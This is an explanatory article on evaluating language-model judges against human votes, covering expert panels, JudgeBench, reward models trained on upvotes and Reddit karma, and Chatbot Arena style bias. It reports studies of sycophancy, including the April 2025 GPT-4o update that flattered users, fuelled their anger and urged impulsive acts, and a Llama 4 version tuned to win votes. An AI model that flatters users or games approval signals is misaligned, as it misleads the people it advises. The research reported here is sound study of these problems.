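Crowdworkers can be much faster. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a project that collected 7,000 annotations from crowdworkers in one day. It also cites a survey in which only 7 of 71 papers on human ratings of summaries described how they checked the ratings' quality. Training, checks and a reference text all affect what a crowd can do. Han and colleagues' annotators had to pass a pilot before they compared answers with a correct one. The law students could likewise compare GPT-5.4's analysis with the court's. A forum post has no reference answer, so crowdworkers who judge its reasoning have a harder task.

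Students or junior researchers in the field are a possible compromise. For *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three master's students with experience of summarising opinions each rated 416 summaries of product reviews on seven criteria. Whenever two of them differed by at least two points on the five-point scale, they discussed the summary and rated it again. If researchers also keep the first ratings, as LMCA does, they can calculate reliability from scores that the discussion hasn't influenced.

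Ordinary readers are better raters than experts for some questions. An expert who already understands a subject may not notice that a post would confuse everyone else. If a forum wants to recommend posts that its members will enjoy, the members' opinions are the right reference even where experts disagree. Asking a random sample of members to read and rate particular posts avoids some of the problems with karma.

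Researchers who aren't sure which panel they need can have two panels rate the same small sample. For example, three specialists and ten regular readers could each score the same 50 posts without seeing the karma or the authors' names. If the two panels' averages agree closely, the choice of panel matters little for posts of that kind. If they don't, the researchers should report the model's agreement with each panel separately, because a single average over all 13 people would mostly reflect the readers.

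## Finding out why agreement is low

When a model judge barely agrees with the votes, the correlation alone doesn't show why. The table lists eight possible causes and a check for each. Several can apply to the same test.

| Possible cause | Check | Result to expect if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The votes are noisy | Estimate the agreement ceiling | Agreement is already close to the ceiling |
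| The votes measure something else | Have experts rate a sample without seeing the votes | The experts disagree with the votes too |
| The model lacks context | Add the discussion or background and ask again | Agreement rises |
| The model uses the scale differently | Compare the order of the scores as well as their size | The order matches but the scores don't |
| The model misunderstood the question | Define the terms and add a few rated examples | Agreement rises on new posts |
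| The model relies on surface features | Change the style but not the argument, then the reverse | Scores follow the style |
| The model judges poorly | Use items with known answers | The model often picks the wrong answer |
| The model is right and the voters are wrong | Use items with known answers, or have experts review disagreements | The model is right where it disagrees with voters |

Noise and the scale are the easiest to check, because a researcher who has the individual ratings needs no new data.

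### Noise and the scale

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a case in which noise can't explain the disagreement. GPT-2, an early language model that is tiny by current standards, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people and two models small enough to run on a personal computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored every answer from 0 to 100.

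The correlation between two people was 0.967 on average, and the average of all nine had a reliability of 0.996. A model's correlation with that average could therefore be expected to reach at most √0.996 = 0.998, and both models were far below this.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 0.265 | 0.364 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
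| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 too high | 9.5 too high |
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |

These results rule out several explanations for the low agreement. Adjusting for the length of the answers made little difference, and the models were too consistent for randomness in their scores to matter. Both models gave scores that were too high, but subtracting 23 points from all of Llama's scores would leave its correlation unchanged at 0.275.

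The results by topic suggest that poor judgement was part of the problem. Llama's correlation with the human scores was 0.59 on factual questions but only 0.03 on mathematics, while Qwen's was 0.68 and 0.51. Both models judged the same answers with the same instructions, and Tiwari compared them with the same human scores, so Llama's low correlation on mathematics probably reflects weak mathematical ability. On reasoning and writing, neither model's correlation was above 0.16. Each topic had only 60 answers, so the individual figures are uncertain.

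Agreement between the nine people was unusually high, perhaps because most of GPT-2's answers were clearly bad. Both judges date from 2024, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to current models.

The scale matters more when researchers measure the size of the errors. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a model that is right about 80% of arguments, where the experts' ratings are all either 0 or 1. If the model also answers 0 or 1, its average squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 and 0.83 instead, the error falls, although its judgement is no better:

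0.8 × 0.17² + 0.2 × 0.83² = 0.16

In 2025, only a few leading models had a lower squared error on LMCA, the set of rated arguments, than a judge that gave every critique the average score. Most of the others still ranked the critiques better than chance, so they had some ability that their squared error didn't show.

A researcher can check whether agreement is low because the model and people use the scale differently by comparing only the order of the scores, or by converting the model's scores to the same average and spread as people's. Conversion can't help if the model gives nearly every post an 8, because the scores then contain almost no information about which posts are better. Asking for scores out of 100, or for comparisons between pairs of posts, may provide some of that information.

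### Context and the question

Missing context can divide even careful experts. One position in LMCA is that selecting a deaf child during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. The deaf child isn't worse off, because that child would never have existed if a different choice had been made.

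A critique that relies on a view many people find plausible looks fairly strong by itself, but a rater who also considers the well-known arguments against that view would give it a lower score. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance these two approaches but didn't always agree on how. A model could disagree with them for the same reason without having misunderstood the argument. A researcher can test this by telling both the model and the raters what background to assume, then comparing their scores again.

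On a forum, the missing context may be an earlier post, a running joke or the rules of the community, as with some of the Reddit comments that models missed in *VASTU*. The added context should not reveal votes or authors' names, because these may raise agreement by letting the model guess which posts were popular.

If the model misunderstood the question, reading its explanations for a dozen scores will often show this. It might treat "quality" as politeness, or mark down a post for not citing academic papers. Defining the terms in the prompt and adding a few rated examples may help.

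Worked examples can also make a model reason more thoroughly. Cooper and colleagues found that a typical mistake was reaching the wrong conclusion after very little reasoning, and that examples prevented some of these mistakes but not all. The researcher should measure any improvement on posts that weren't among the examples.

### Two models with the same low correlation

Suppose models A and B score the same 200 forum posts, and each model's scores correlate at 0.2 with the human votes. The votes are fairly reliable, so noise in them limits the correlation to at most 0.9. Correcting for this noise raises each model's correlation only to 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement.

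The researcher then asks five experts to rate the posts without seeing the votes, the authors' names or the models' scores.

| Correlation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with votes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model with experts | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Experts with votes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The experts' ratings contain noise too. If the ceiling for their average is 0.85, the corrected correlation with the experts is 0.6 ÷ 0.85 = 0.71 for model A and 0.24 for model B. The correlation between experts and votes has noise on both sides, so the researcher divides it by both ceilings:

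0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.85) = 0.26

The experts and the voters therefore valued largely different things.

The experts' judgements correlated with votes no better than model A's did, so rejecting model A for its low correlation would mean rejecting the experts too. The result supports using model A to find posts that these experts would rate highly. The votes may still be useful, because readers may have rewarded clear writing or practical advice, which the experts' instructions may not have covered.

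Model A's agreement with the experts doesn't prove that it recognises good arguments. Both may give higher scores to posts with an academic tone, for example. The researcher could test this by rewriting some posts in a plainer style and asking for new scores.

Model B and the votes each have a correlation of 0.2 with the experts, and 0.2 with each other, so the correlations alone aren't enough to conclude that model B is a poor judge. The researcher also needs to know about the experts, for example whether they read each post carefully and understood the subject. If they did, model B is a poor guide to quality as the experts define it.

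The correlations also don't show what is wrong with model B. It may lack ability, but it may also lack context or have misinterpreted the question. The researcher can try adding context or clarifying the question before giving up on the model. The evidence against model B would be stronger if the experts and the votes had correlated at 0.7, because two very different groups would then agree with each other but not with the model.

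With 200 posts, the 95% interval for the correlation with experts runs from 0.50 to 0.68 for model A and from 0.06 to 0.33 for model B. With only 30 posts, the intervals would be 0.31 to 0.79 for model A and −0.17 to 0.52 for model B. Because these overlap, the researcher might not be able to tell the models apart.

If expert time is scarce, it is more efficient to have them rate posts on which the model and the votes disagree. Take posts that a model scores one standard deviation above average and the votes put one standard deviation below. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a regression on the correlations in the table predicts the experts' average rating of such posts:

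- Model A: 0.58 × 1 + 0.08 × (−1) = 0.5 standard deviations above average
- Model B: 0.17 × 1 + 0.17 × (−1) = 0, exactly average

About 40 such posts would usually be enough to distinguish the two models. They are rare, so the researcher may have to run the model on a few thousand posts to find them, but this costs much less than having experts read that many. The experts should also rate some posts that voters favoured but the model did not rate highly, mixed in at random so that the experts can't guess which answer the researcher expects.

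### Top scores for worthless critiques

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an experiment in which a model disagreed with experts mainly by rating bad arguments too highly. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to rate critiques from LMCA with a single digit from 0 to 9, and averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They then trained the model on a few hundred of the experts' ratings and tested it on critiques it hadn't seen.

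The researchers repeated this with five different divisions of the data, and the trained model ranked the critiques better than the untrained one every time. On average, training closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. The table shows results from one of the five tests for critiques that the experts rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

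| Worthless critiques | Number | Untrained model's average score | Untrained model gave 0.9 or more | Trained model gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model may have mistaken the fluency and confidence of machine-written text for quality. The way the dataset grew could also explain this. To find difficult examples, Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques with models and had their best model judges rate them. They kept some on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly, including some they overrated. The worthless machine-written critiques in LMCA may therefore be unusually deceptive, whatever their style.

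*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes this selection as fairly weak, since nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular. Rewriting the worthless human critiques in a typical chatbot style would directly test whether style raises the untrained model's scores. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the model also gave worthless human critiques an average score of 0.62.

It is also unclear what the training taught the model. It may have learned to recognise bad arguments, or just that machine-written critiques are usually bad, which is true in this dataset. The researchers tested the model on paraphrased critiques, and it kept its advantage over the untrained model, so the improvement can't come only from memorising phrases in the training data.

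However, a paraphrase leaves many features of a text intact. The new version may be about as long as the original, contain the same number of objections and sound just as confident. A model that relied on any of these features would still pass, and the researchers acknowledge that superficial cues could survive the rewriting.

The untrained model's scores hardly changed when the critiques were reworded. But the same model gave top marks to 29% of the worthless machine-written critiques, so a model can score paraphrases consistently and still judge badly. The stable scores are also slight evidence that particular wording didn't mislead the model, though the critiques' tone might have.

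Translation into Mandarin changes the text more thoroughly. With this change, the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five tests. The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early, so they trained a new version for four times as long on one division of the data. The table gives the new version's ranking error, where lower is better.

| Language of the critiques | Untrained | Original training | Longer training |
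|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

After longer training, the improvement was almost as large in Mandarin as in English, so it probably doesn't depend on English phrasing. This is only one test, and a translation still keeps the length and structure of the original.

A paraphrase test should be paired with a second test that keeps the style but breaks the argument. For example, a researcher could edit a critique so that it attacks a claim the position never made, without changing its tone or length. A good judge should score the edited critique much lower. The judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* usually passed the style test but failed the substance test, so passing the first is weak evidence of passing the second.

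Training on only a few hundred ratings improved agreement a lot, so the model's low agreement before training probably came partly from applying the wrong standard, not just from a lack of ability. But the same small group of experts supplied the ratings for both training and testing, so the model may have learned some of their personal preferences. Measuring how well both versions of the model agree with philosophers outside the group would show how much of the improvement extends to other experts.

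### Flattery and "Am I the Asshole"

Some researchers treat a model's disagreement with a crowd as evidence of sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They use the Reddit community "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. The highest-scoring comment decides the official verdict.

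Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, gave eight models 2,000 posts in which the top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 in which it didn't. When the top comment blamed the poster, the models cleared them 42% of the time on average, with a range from 18% to 65%. In one case, the poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The top comment blamed the poster, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

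When a model clears a poster whom the top comment blamed, it may be flattering the poster, but it may also be more lenient than the commenter or have missed something in the story. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) describes a poster who refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who was too anxious to ask for it. The top comment blamed the poster because her sister risked an unwanted pregnancy. Most of the seven models considered only whether it is right to push an anxious person to face her fears, and four of them found the poster not at fault. A test based on the verdict would count those four answers as flattery, although the models seem to have overlooked the risk of pregnancy.

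Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared the models with Reddit's verdicts on 10,826 posts from 2022 and 2023. Reddit's verdict on 76% of the posts was "not the asshole", meaning that only the other person was at fault, so a judge that always gave this verdict would have matched Reddit that often. GPT-4 agreed most closely with the verdicts, but its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34.

Some of the disagreement between Redditors and the seven models, all now old, clearly had nothing to do with flattery. Llama 2 7B blamed the poster in 79% of cases, compared with 17% for Redditors. Mistral 7B blamed either both people or neither in 75% of cases, while Redditors rarely chose these verdicts. These lopsided results suggest that the models were misusing the labels, which a researcher could notice from the overall percentages before comparing individual verdicts.

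The verdict is also a weak reference. It comes from one comment, whose score depends partly on how early it appeared, and the commenters have usually heard only the poster's side. A better reference would be the share of all commenters who blamed the poster, especially if the researcher used only posts on which nearly everyone agreed.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) rely less on the crowd's votes in *ELEPHANT*, a later version of the project with 11 models. They took 1,591 posts in which Reddit users had sided with the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. A model that applies consistent standards, whatever they are, should not side with the storyteller in both versions. On average, the models sided with both storytellers in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

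This is a much better test of flattery, because a model can pass it even if its morals differ from those of Reddit's users. But the test still partly depends on their votes. The models could answer only "You're the asshole" or "Not the asshole", so a model that judged neither person to be in the wrong would presumably have answered "Not the asshole" for both. The main reason to count this as a mistake is that Reddit had blamed one of them.

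A lenient judge will also clear both people fairly often. If a model cleared 70% of storytellers at random, it would clear both people in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, even if it had no tendency to flatter anyone. To distinguish leniency from flattery, a researcher can present the conflict as a story about other people, so there is no user to please. Cheng and colleagues tried this as a remedy for sycophancy.

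| Model | Cleared both, user's own story | Cleared both, story about others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 68% |

If the models had cleared both people mainly to please the user, the rates should have fallen further. The small changes suggest that much of the effect comes from leniency or from believing the side the story presents. Trusting a one-sided account too much is still a fault in an adviser, but a different one from flattery.

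Some of the rewritten stories were also inaccurate. Wang (2026) audited the benchmark in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found that 52% of the rewrites had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out what the other person did wrong, a model is right to clear that person. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial. Wang also found signs of real sycophancy when changing the prompts, especially where the model was already uncertain.

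Cheng and colleagues also measured how often models comforted the user, gave vague answers or accepted the user's description of events. On posts where Reddit had blamed the poster, the models did these things 46 percentage points more often than people. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the human answers were the top comments on posts chosen for their harsh verdicts. But the difference was 47 points on general requests for advice, which the researchers hadn't selected this way. The models were more soothing than the people in these datasets, whether or not that was wrong in any particular case.

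A crowd's verdict is more useful for comparing two versions of the same model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 pairs of stories to four newer models, both through the API that software developers use and through the ordinary chat website. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both people in 82% of cases through the API but only 43% on the website. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24 percentage points higher on the website.

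Errors in Reddit's verdicts or in the rewritten stories can't easily explain these gaps, because both conditions used the same stories. Hidden instructions on the websites might explain them, but the study can't show which feature was responsible. Because of these gaps, a researcher who tests a model through its API may reach the wrong conclusion about the chatbot most people use. Klem and Peters caution that the verdicts come from one online community and are not an objective moral standard.

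Reddit's verdicts can help researchers find cases worth studying and compare models on the same stories, but they can't show that a model was flattering the user in a particular case. A stronger test would include "nobody was at fault" as an answer and have people check both versions of each story.

### Items with known answers

When a model and a crowd disagree, we can check which is right about a mathematics problem but not about a family quarrel. Suppose a model and a group of crowdworkers compare pairs of answers to mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and they disagree on 100 pairs. If the model chose the correct answer in 80 of these, most of the disagreement comes from the crowdworkers' mistakes, whereas if it did so in only 20, most comes from the model's.

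Adding pairs of correct answers that differ in style helps to identify differences in taste. If the model and the crowd both choose correct answers over wrong ones but disagree on these pairs, the cause is probably a difference in taste. If the model also chooses many wrong answers, taste can't be the whole explanation.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) created *JudgeBench*, a widely used set of pairs with known answers, because they doubted that crowdworkers could reliably judge difficult answers in a short time. They argue that people may choose a wrong answer because it is longer or sounds more plausible. In their view, a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is wrong, but it is a better answer than "1+1=2", which is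 true but irrelevant.

The researchers built the pairs as follows:

1. They took difficult questions with known answers from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.
2. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times.
3. They checked which answers were correct, and dropped questions where all the answers were right or all were wrong.
4. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.

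Using one model for both answers keeps their style similar, so a judge can't do well just by preferring a particular model's writing. It also makes the pairs difficult, since GPT-4o couldn't answer these questions consistently. Some correct answers failed the automatic check because of their format, so the researchers used a second model to find and remove them. The final set contained 350 pairs.

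Judges saw each pair in both orders, and a judge that changed its choice counted as wrong. In 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. But under this scoring rule, a judge that guesses afresh each time chooses the correct answer in both orders only 25% of the time. A judge that recognised the correct answer in a third of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score:

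1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 50%

A judge that scores near 50% may still have some ability, because it could recognise some correct answers and be inconsistent on the others.

Because GPT-4o wrote all the answers, the set may be unfairly hard for GPT-4o to judge. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) explains that a second set of 270 pairs, with answers written by a Claude model, helps to check for this. If a judge does much worse on one model's answers than on another's, the source of the answers may be affecting the result.

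Later work tried to improve on the early scores. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), extra training improved Llama 3.1 8B's result by 14%, while reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, chose correctly 59% to 64% of the time. *Verdict* (2025) describes a judge that calls a model four times to argue for and against the two answers, and a fifth time to decide. Newer models do far better. In Norman and colleagues' 2026 audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 96% of the pairs. So a strong current model that disagrees with voters is less likely to lack basic reasoning ability than a 2024 model was.

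A model that is good at checkable problems may still judge open-ended arguments poorly. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared models with and without an extended "thinking" mode, which had greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. Thinking made little difference to how well the models ranked philosophical critiques. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error was 0.086 with thinking and 0.090 without, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.112 with and 0.098 without. The researchers suspect that training on problems with checkable answers had not carried over to conceptual ones.

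This may be changing. In a small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8's error was 0.050 when it reasoned in writing and 0.065 when it scored immediately. Still, a high score on JudgeBench is weak evidence that a model can judge an essay on ethics.

Forum posts have no answer key, but a researcher can create a partial one by planting errors. The researcher takes 50 sound posts and makes two copies of each. In one copy, they change a number or a step that the conclusion depends on. In the other, they make an equally small but harmless change, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The model then scores each copy separately.

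If the model lowers its score for 45 of the copies with planted errors and only 5 of the copies with harmless changes, it can detect this kind of error, and its disagreement with voters probably has another cause. If it lowers its score equally often for both, it is missing mistakes a careful reader should catch. Giving the same copies to ordinary readers would show whether they catch the mistakes. The test covers only the kinds of error the researcher planted, so a model could pass it and still be poor at recognising an original idea or a misleading choice of evidence.

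## Why high agreement can mislead

A model judge can agree closely with votes for reasons that have little to do with good judgement. The model's judgements and the votes may favour the same superficial features, the model may have information about who wrote a post or how readers received it, or the test may contain mostly easy comparisons. Agreement is also weaker evidence of quality when developers have trained a model to win votes.

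### Shared preferences for length and tone

A shared preference for length can account for much of a model's agreement with votes. The simplest check is to pair posts whose lengths differ by less than 10% and count how often the model prefers the one with more votes. A judge that only counts words would be right about half the time on these pairs. If there are too few of them, the researcher can instead choose pairs so that the longer post has more votes in half of them, as Fein and colleagues did for Reddit stories. Long posts are sometimes better because they contain more evidence, so researchers should report agreement both with and without controlling for length.

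Tone is harder to match, but a researcher can vary it on purpose. Suppose a sound argument and a flawed one each come in a cautious and a confident version, and people and a model both give these scores out of 10:

| | Cautious | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 5 | 8 |
| Flawed argument | 4 | 7 |

The model's scores match people's perfectly, but both add three points for confidence and only one for soundness, so a confident but flawed argument scores higher than a cautious but sound one.

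Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a similar preference among crowdworkers. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously, and in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. A judge that measured only assertiveness would therefore have agreed fairly well with the quality ratings.

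Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't prove that confidence misled the raters. The error counts are stronger evidence. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers and found that crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased.

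In another experiment, factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than a refusal to answer did. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors when an answer belonged to a different question, although irrelevance doesn't make a statement false. A bad overall impression seems to have affected how they judged the details.

The models in these experiments are old, but voters still liked an upbeat tone in 2025. Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena, used a language model to classify the tone of chatbots' answers. Arena reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The very positive answers may also have been better in other ways, so tone may not explain all of this advantage.

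### Recognised authors and remembered scores

A model may recognise an author from a name, a link to an earlier post or a remark about the author's job. Removing these details helps, but the writing style or subject may still reveal the author. The researcher can ask the model to guess the author, then calculate agreement separately for the posts where it guessed wrongly. The researcher can also show the model the same post once under a famous name and once under an unknown one. Any consistent difference between the scores is due to the name.

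Forum pages often display a post's karma next to its text, so a model may have seen both in training. Asking it to recall the karma can reveal this, but a wrong answer doesn't rule it out. It is better to use posts newer than the model's training data and switch off web search.

Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.6 with the karma of posts from before the end of its training data, and at 0.4 with the karma of later posts. With 100 posts in each group, the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06). With 300 in each, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.001), but the model still might not have memorized the older posts' karma, because the newer posts may have noisier votes or cover subjects that are harder to judge.

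An older model can help separate these explanations if its training data ended before either group of posts appeared. If its correlation falls about as much as the newer model's, the cause is probably the posts. If only the newer model's correlation falls, memory is more likely.

New items can also repeat old ones. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Chatbot Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at Cohere, examined questions that the site had sent to Cohere's models. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. A researcher who relies on recent items should therefore search for earlier copies as well as check dates.

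### Easy comparisons

Two judges can have the same overall agreement with votes but very different abilities. In this example, each judge has to choose the better of two posts:

| Pairs | Share of the test | Judge A is right | Judge B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post is obviously better | 70% | 98% | 90% |
| The posts are close in quality | 30% | 52% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 84% | 84% |

Judge A would be better at removing spam, but it barely beats guessing when both posts are reasonable. Judge B would be more useful for choosing which good posts to recommend. Reporting results for close pairs separately shows this difference.

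Human votes on close pairs are noisy, so independent ratings from several people, or items with known answers, are a better test of a model's judgement of them.

Another way to make a test harder is to add bad items that look good. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) mixed the real answers to each Stack Exchange question with about 40 answers to related questions. Popular answers were more likely to be added, so length and style were little help in telling them from the real ones. A judge had to notice whether an answer addressed the question.

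Rosset and colleagues scored a judge by dividing 1 by the position at which it ranked the most upvoted answer, then averaging the results, so a judge that always ranked that answer first would score 1. A model trained only on upvotes scored 0.31. When they also trained it to recognise answers to the wrong question, it scored 0.64.

### A model trained only on upvotes

Developers can use people's votes to train a preference model, a program that scores answers, and then train a chatbot to get high scores. This changes what agreement with votes means because, according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Among existing posts, the confident ones may often be more accurate. But a chatbot trained to get votes may learn to sound confident without becoming more accurate, which makes votes a worse guide to the accuracy of its answers.

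Rosset and colleagues trained their preference model on data from 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, but didn't use it to train a chatbot. The first version learned only to score answers with more upvotes above those with fewer. In one test, ChatGPT wrote one answer using relevant sources and another using only irrelevant ones. This version of the model scored the answer with relevant sources higher in 31% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

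To fix this, the researchers added training pairs in which one answer should clearly be better. Besides answers to the wrong question, they also used answers written with and without sources, answers with false claims inserted, answers based on irrelevant sources, and combinations of the two most upvoted answers. They had human annotators check samples and dropped any type of pair for which the annotators chose the intended answer less than 70% of the time.

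| Test | Upvotes alone | With all the added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers relevant sources to irrelevant ones | 31% | 93% |
| Prefers the combined answer to the most upvoted one | 26% | 97% |
| Prefers an answer written with sources to one without | 70% | 53% |
| Agrees with people on difficult research questions | 38% | 67% |

The remedy greatly improved most results but made the model worse at preferring answers written with sources. The 93% is also less impressive than it looks, because the model had trained on pairs of the same kind. A version that hadn't seen such pairs scored 82%, which is better evidence that it had learned something general.

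Much of the original failure may have come from applying a model trained on human answers to machine-written ones, rather than from upvotes. Most people who answer a question on Stack Exchange at least try to address it, so the training data contained few irrelevant answers, and none written by machines. Training the model on answers to the wrong question didn't improve its agreement with people on the research questions, which was 34%, but adding pairs of ChatGPT's answers, written with and without sources, raised it to 57%.

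### Training chatbots on Reddit karma

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained language models to write replies that would score well on Reddit. They first trained a small model on about 360,000 comments to predict whether a comment would get at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. It was right 71% of the time. They then used its predictions as the reward for training six other models, in one version on ordinary chat conversations and in another on Reddit conversations.

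Training on ordinary chat made five of the six models less toxic, and most also became better at recognising the sentiment of a text. All six improved on a test of humour, but the largest gain was only from 0.498 to 0.514. If half the items in the test were jokes, guessing would score 0.5, so the models may have learned very little about humour.

All six models also did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. These models had never trained directly on Reddit comments, so Scott and Roberts conclude that the karma reward itself works against accuracy. Scott and Roberts describe the drop in accuracy as consistent across all conditions, but their figures show that three of the six models improved on this test after training on Reddit conversations.

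The models lost little general knowledge, which makes it less likely that the training had simply damaged them. But the experiment didn't compare karma with an unrelated reward, so it's hard to tell how much of the loss in truthfulness came from karma and how much from this kind of training.

In a second experiment, the researchers also told the predictor which community a comment came from and when it appeared. With this information, it predicted karma more accurately but worked less well as a reward for training Falcon 1B, one of the two models they tested it on.

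| | Falcon 1B before training | Trained with the original predictor | Trained with the better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the karma predictor | – | 0.750 | 0.772 |
| Humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |

Scott and Roberts think the better predictor relied on shortcuts. Knowing the community and time of a comment helps predict its karma, but doesn't help a chatbot write a better reply. The results for the second model, Pythia 1B, were mixed, since the better predictor led to lower toxicity and sycophancy scores. So the experiment shows that using a predictor that matches votes more closely can produce a worse chatbot, but not that it usually does.

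### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem affected ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind the chatbot, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

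OpenAI trains its models by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

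OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the problem. Automated test results were generally good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the positive response from users, which it later said was wrong. The update reached all users on 25 April, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

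The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which of two answers users prefer. If users like flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

However, the thumbs data may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't estimate how much each change contributed. Its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let experts' concerns block a release even when users like the new model.

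### Style and votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena turns people's votes into a ranking by giving each chatbot a strength that predicts how often it will beat the others. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much of this strength came from style. They added terms for length and for three kinds of formatting: headers, bold text and lists. With only length included, the calculation is:

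log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + w × (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

The votes determine w, the weight given to length. Suppose two chatbots are equally strong, w is 1, and their answers are 600 and 300 words long. The length term is 300 ÷ 900 = 0.33, so the longer answer has a 58% chance of winning. Without this term, the chatbot with the longer answer would get a higher strength estimate.

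After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, found a weight for length about eight times the weight for headers. It also adjusted for tone and emojis, which lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

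The adjusted ranking may differ from the true order of quality. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and the adjustment would remove credit that the chatbot deserved. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised experiments. For example, researchers could show different voters a long and a short version of the same answer.

Meta had designed the experimental version of Llama 4 to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators also put the publicly available version on the site and changed their rules.

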